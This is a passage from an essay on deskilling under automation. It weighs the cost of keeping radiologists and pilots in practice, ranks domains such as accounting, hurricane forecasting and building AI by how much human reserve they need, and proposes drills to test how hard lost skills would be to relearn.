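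Suppose that once in 20 years an update makes the system miss 200 diagnoses a year instead of 20. If the radiologists are in practice, they notice after a month and the hospital restores the previous version, so the fault causes about 15 extra missed diagnoses. If they are out of practice, the hospital takes a year to find out, and the fault causes 180. Over 20 years, practice causes 80 missed diagnoses and prevents 165. If such faults happened only once a century, practice would cause 400 missed diagnoses and prevent the same 165, so the hospital would miss fewer diagnoses if it let the skill lapse.

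The hospital could avoid most of this harm by having radiologists read the practice scans before the system does, with a second radiologist settling disagreements. If their errors were independent, the hospital would miss fewer than one of the 100 patients, which is better than the system does alone. Real errors overlap because some scans mislead everybody, but patients might well be no worse off than with the system alone. The hospital would still have to pay for the radiologists' time, and the same money might save more patients if it were spent on nurses.

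This solution doesn't work when people have to act at once. A pilot can't land by hand and then let the autopilot try the same landing, so passengers bear any extra risk of the manual landing. ICAO considers it undeniable that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents. An airline that made its pilots fly by hand most of the time would give up some of that safety to prepare for rare failures. Capping the accuracy of AI advice would be even worse, because every patient or passenger would be affected.

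### Choosing which domains to protect

No society can maintain a full reserve in every domain, so it should favour domains where failure would do great harm and go unnoticed for a long time, and where the skill would be hard to relearn. The table gives rough judgements of how several domains meet these criteria.

| Domain | Harm from a failure | Time to notice | Relearning | Sensible reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
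| Fixed-asset accounting | Fines and wrong accounts | Months | A year or two, with teachers | A few specialists whom many firms share |
| Hurricane tracks | Deaths from late evacuations | Days | Years | A small expert group and public scoring of forecasts |
| Flying airliners | Hundreds of deaths | Seconds or minutes | Months in a simulator | Skilled pilots on every flight |
| Child protection | Lasting harm to families | Years, or never | Years, with poor feedback | Many practitioners who judge cases themselves |
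| Building AI | Faults that spread to other domains | Hours for poor performance, perhaps years for bad criteria | Unknown, possibly very hard | Several independent groups able to examine and build systems |

Flying is an exception to the rule that fast feedback reduces the need for experts. Everyone on board may know within a minute that something is wrong, but there is no time to bring in an expert. When people must respond that quickly, the reserve experts must already be there. By contrast, a hurricane forecaster whose model fails can usually switch to an older one before the next storm.

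The difficulty of relearning is the hardest criterion to judge in advance. Eugene Wigner underestimated how hard it would be to design an atomic bomb, and AccComp's managers made a similar mistake about fixed assets. An institution can estimate it better with a drill in which staff work through old cases for a week without the system and an outside expert marks the results. If AccComp had done this in 2014, it would probably have discovered what its accountants had forgotten while FAMSyst could still do the work.
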